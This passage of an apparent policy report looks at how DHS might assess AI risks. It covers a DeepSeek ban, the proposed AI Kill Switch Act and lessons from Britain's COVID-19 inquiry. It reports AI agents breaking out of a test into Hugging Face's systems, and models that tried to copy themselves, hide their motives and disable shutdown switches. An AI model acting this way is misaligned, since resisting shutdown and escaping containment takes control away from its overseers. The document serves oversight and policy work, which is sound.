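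The order also covers less than the risk that prompted it. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, some of Mullin's privacy concerns could apply to other Chinese models and to American ones. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, but the order names only DeepSeek, so an agency could comply by switching to a model from one of the other five. The risk register entry should therefore cover foreign AI in federal systems rather than a single company. At the first yearly review, DHS should count the products agencies removed and the exceptions CISA granted, and find out what the agencies now use instead.

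### What DHS can order, and what it cannot

Mullin's order binds federal civilian agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that supply them. CISA's directives bind only those agencies. A city water department can keep using DeepSeek, and DHS can only advise against it.

DHS has even less power over the companies that build AI. When the government wanted Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market in June 2026, the Commerce Department had to use export controls. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give DHS a power designed for the purpose. They introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

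The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if a company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to cut off users and shut the system down, and would have 15 days to report a serious incident to DHS. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to respond in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

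Lieu's office described this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower, because the Secretary could issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". An incident means that the AI did one of these things outside testing:

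- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- did something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in damage;
- hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Even an alarming projection in the risk register would therefore not be enough for an order. The team's work would matter more for the rules that DHS would have to update every year. The rules would define which systems the law covers, and DHS would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down when there is evidence of a credible risk.

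The exclusion of testing is a serious weakness. The Hugging Face break-in started in a test and involved an unreleased model, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover it. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without requiring a controlled environment. The June case probably falls outside the bill too. Researchers had found a way around the safeguards on an Anthropic model, but the model had not resisted a shutdown or killed anyone. Lieu's office cited both cases as problems that the bill addresses. Congress could remove much of the doubt by stating that the exclusion ends once a system reaches a network outside the test.

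Fifteen days is also a long time to wait for a report when agents can take control of a company's machines in less than a day, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Other objections concern who would hold the power. According to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*, critics worry that a Secretary could use a shutdown order as a political weapon. The Trump administration has barred Anthropic from federal use and called it "radical left", after the company refused to let its models power autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the same Secretary would decide, the order would stay in force, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could then go to a federal appeals court, though the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. An order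 has to take effect quickly to be useful in an emergency, so the better protection would be a court hearing within a few days.

Businesses that depend on a model would also suffer if it stopped without warning, as TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The sponsors partly anticipated this by requiring DHS to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The technical objection is harder to answer, because AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. A shutdown order also could not recall an open model like DeepSeek's.

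Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the same day. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That standard suits a risk process better, because the government could act on a well-supported projection without waiting for ten deaths. But the power would belong to the Commerce Department, which does not protect water plants or pipelines, so DHS would need a formal way to share its findings with Commerce.

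In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, but that is unlikely because the House has moved slowly on AI. Eleven AI bills passed the Science Committee in July, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The bill's chances will improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and Lieu takes the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate. That is four short of the 60 they usually need to end debate, and Trump could still veto the bill.

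### The wrong pandemic

More legal power would not help a department that had prepared for the wrong danger. The United Kingdom made this mistake even though its risk process was much older and better established than anything DHS has for AI. The government had assessed national risks since 2005 and published a version for the public since 2008, and pandemic influenza was at the top every time. Yet *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into COVID-19, concluded that the country was "ill prepared for dealing with a catastrophic emergency".

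The assessments had two scenarios for infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic that would kill 750,000 people, or 820,000 in the 2019 version. The other was a new disease other than influenza, which officials in 2019 expected to kill 200. They based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, although their scientific advisers had warned that they could not estimate how large such an outbreak might be. By June 2023 COVID-19 had contributed to more than 225,000 deaths in the country, over a thousand times the 200 in the second scenario.

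Hallett, a former judge who chairs the inquiry, identified five flaws in the assessments. Each could easily appear in a register of AI risks.

| Flaw in the British assessments | How it could appear in an AI register |
|---|---|
| One scenario stood for every kind of pandemic | One entry on criminals stands for every kind of AI break-in |
| Officials planned to cope with deaths, not to stop the spread | Utilities practise manual control, but nobody limits what agents can reach |
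| They neglected knock-on effects, including those of the response | DHS orders a model shut down without checking which hospitals use it |
| They overlooked people in poor health or poverty | Ratings assume a large utility, although many small ones have no security staff |
| They did not connect the assessment to what the country could do | A rating counts on help from CISA staff who have left |

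Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the assessments, told the inquiry that the unit didn't have enough staff to prepare several scenarios for each risk. That is a fair point about an assessment that covered every national emergency, but a small AI team could prepare several for each risk that reaches the Secretary. Three scenarios for each of ten risks, at two days per scenario, would take 60 days a year.

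Hallett also wanted officials to give less weight to likelihood, because very unlikely events can be disastrous. She was right that a low probability should not keep a risk off the list. But likelihood has to count when the Secretary chooses between measures, or every imaginable catastrophe would have an equal claim on the budget. British officials' worst mistake was to assume that the next outbreak of a new disease would be about as large as the last one. A team would repeat that mistake if it assumed that the next uninstructed AI agent would also be looking for test answers.

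The British government also failed to follow up warnings. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic, which showed that the country could not cope with a severe one. A ministerial committee discussed the exercise in February 2017 without mentioning that conclusion. The government then set up a board to carry out improvements, and the ministerial committee never met again. The board left out three of the subjects that ministers had raised, including how to limit people's movements, and did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from July 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

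Cygnus had an owner and a deadline, so the decision record needs more than those two fields. Hallett recommended that governments publish the findings of every exercise within three months and a plan of action within six. DHS could copy both deadlines, but not her recommendation to reassess the national strategy at least every three years, because even one year is too long for AI.

### How a yearly duty disappears

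The British process went on for years while its preparations decayed, whereas the yearly US assessments of AI in critical infrastructure stopped being compulsory. In December 2024 GAO urged DHS to improve its guidance quickly, so that agencies could use it for their second round of assessments in January 2025. On 20 January Trump revoked Biden's entire order, which covered much besides infrastructure, so the requirement ended without anyone having to argue that the assessments were useless.

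DHS still has its three categories of AI risk and its improved template, and the agencies are still responsible for their infrastructure sectors. But better guidance is waiting on a wider review that was not due to produce its instructions until June 2026, and DHS told GAO that agencies would then need more time to plan. An agency can assess its sector's AI risks voluntarily, but no one can now require it to.

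The department has also lost people who could do the work. According to press reports, about 1,000 people left CISA during 2025, close to a third of its staff. That returned the agency to roughly its 2022 size, but it now has more to do, including the DeepSeek exceptions and its tasks under Trump's June 2026 order. I&A's staff halved in the same year. The totals don't show how many of those who left understood AI, but both offices would be much less willing to lend analysts to a risk team.

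The head of the risk team should be required to write to the Secretary and the inspector general whenever a report is more than a week late, so that a lapse is harder to miss. Somebody would then have to explain why the report was missing, although the rule would not force anyone to write it.

### Checking the process

A process can deliver every report on time and still be wrong, so DHS needs several kinds of check.

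| Check | Who does it | How often | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring old forecasts | The team's statistician | Every quarter | Errors about rare events |
| Challenge to the top ratings | Outside specialists with clearances | Every year | Faults in the register as a whole |
| Review of the whole method | An independent scientific body | Every two years | Sudden changes between reviews |
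| Audit of decisions | The inspector general or GAO | In the first year, then every three years | Bad judgements that followed the rules |
| Hearings | Congress | Every year | Anything members don't know to ask about |

Scoring is the cheapest check, but the register alone would not give the statistician enough to score. Suppose 20 entries reach their stated dates in a year, and the team gave each a 5 percent chance. If the estimates are right, the chance that none of the events happens is

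0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If the true chance is 10 percent for each, so that the team has underestimated the risks by half, the chance of a quiet year is still

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

A year without incidents would therefore prove very little. The team should also make about 50 forecasts a year on more ordinary questions, such as whether VulnCheck will list more than 400 newly exploited software flaws in the next quarter. A Brier score for those forecasts would show within a year or two whether the team's probabilities are generally reliable, though not whether it is right about catastrophes.

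An outside reviewer can catch mistakes that scores would not reveal. The British government commissioned the first external review of its security risk assessment from the Royal Academy of Engineering in January 2021, a year into the pandemic. The academy recommended considering a range of scenarios for each risk, advice that ministers could have had ten years earlier for very little money. Hallett also recommended regular use of "red teams", outsiders who challenge the official view. For AI, one team could spend a week each year trying to show that the Secretary's list of ten contains the wrong risks.

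An auditor takes a sample of 20 decisions and checks whether the named owner did the work and whether the proof exists. British officials said repeatedly between 2008 and 2019 that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, never received one and was not satisfied that it had existed. DHS's missing plan was not discovered for four years, so the first audit should come early.

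Congress can question DHS in public. Senator Maggie Hassan will chair the Senate homeland security committee from January 2027 and has promised that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety, according to CBS News. She could ask Mullin whether DHS ever wrote the report it promised in 2020, which office would write it now, and, in a closed session, which warnings about AI he has declined to act on. Senators may prefer to question AI companies about GAO's covert tests, because that would make a more dramatic televised hearing. Congress may also divide the subject among many committees. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a single House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

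A public version lets outsiders score the forecasts and notice a missing issue, and it can reach people who need the findings. The association representing English and Welsh councils obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020, and it did not learn of a separate coronavirus exercise until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about matters such as quarantine would have changed local planning. But publication is not enough by itself. Britain had a public risk register for more than a decade before COVID-19, and it contained the same mistakes as the secret one.

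### Independence and closeness

None of these checks would protect an analyst whose finding contradicts the president. On 14 September 2026 Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If a DHS panel then put the chance of losing control of AI at several percent, the Secretary would receive an official estimate of a risk the president had already dismissed. The analysts might lower the estimate without being ordered to, or quietly decide that the entry needed more study.

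The case for independence is that analysts outside the department could report such a figure without worrying about their careers. Hallett found that British advisers lacked the freedom to dissent and that "groupthink" often undermined their advice. She recommended an independent body, set up by law, to advise the government on emergencies and consult people outside it.

But an independent body can be easier to ignore, and it may not see the intelligence or company secrets needed for a good rating. A team inside the department can learn what the Secretary is about to decide and get a page to the right person that afternoon. Hallett took this concern seriously too, recommending that the prime minister or a deputy personally chair the committee responsible for emergencies because warnings had been getting lost among too many groups.

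DHS could get most of both advantages by keeping the team close to the Secretary and the reviewers outside. The head of the team would have the final word on ratings, and the Secretary could attach a written disagreement but not change them. The outside reviewers would see both the ratings and any disagreement. Congress could give the head a fixed term and require the Secretary to explain an early dismissal to the homeland security committees. An internal rule would be quicker to introduce, but the next Secretary could easily cancel it.

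The pressure on the risk team would increase if Congress gave DHS the power to shut AI systems down. A company would have a strong reason to lobby over the wording of a rating, and a White House in dispute with a company might want a harsh rating. The team should therefore rate kinds of danger, and separate investigators at CISA should establish what a particular company's system did. Otherwise a court reviewing a shutdown order would have good reason to ask whether the team had written its rating to justify the order.
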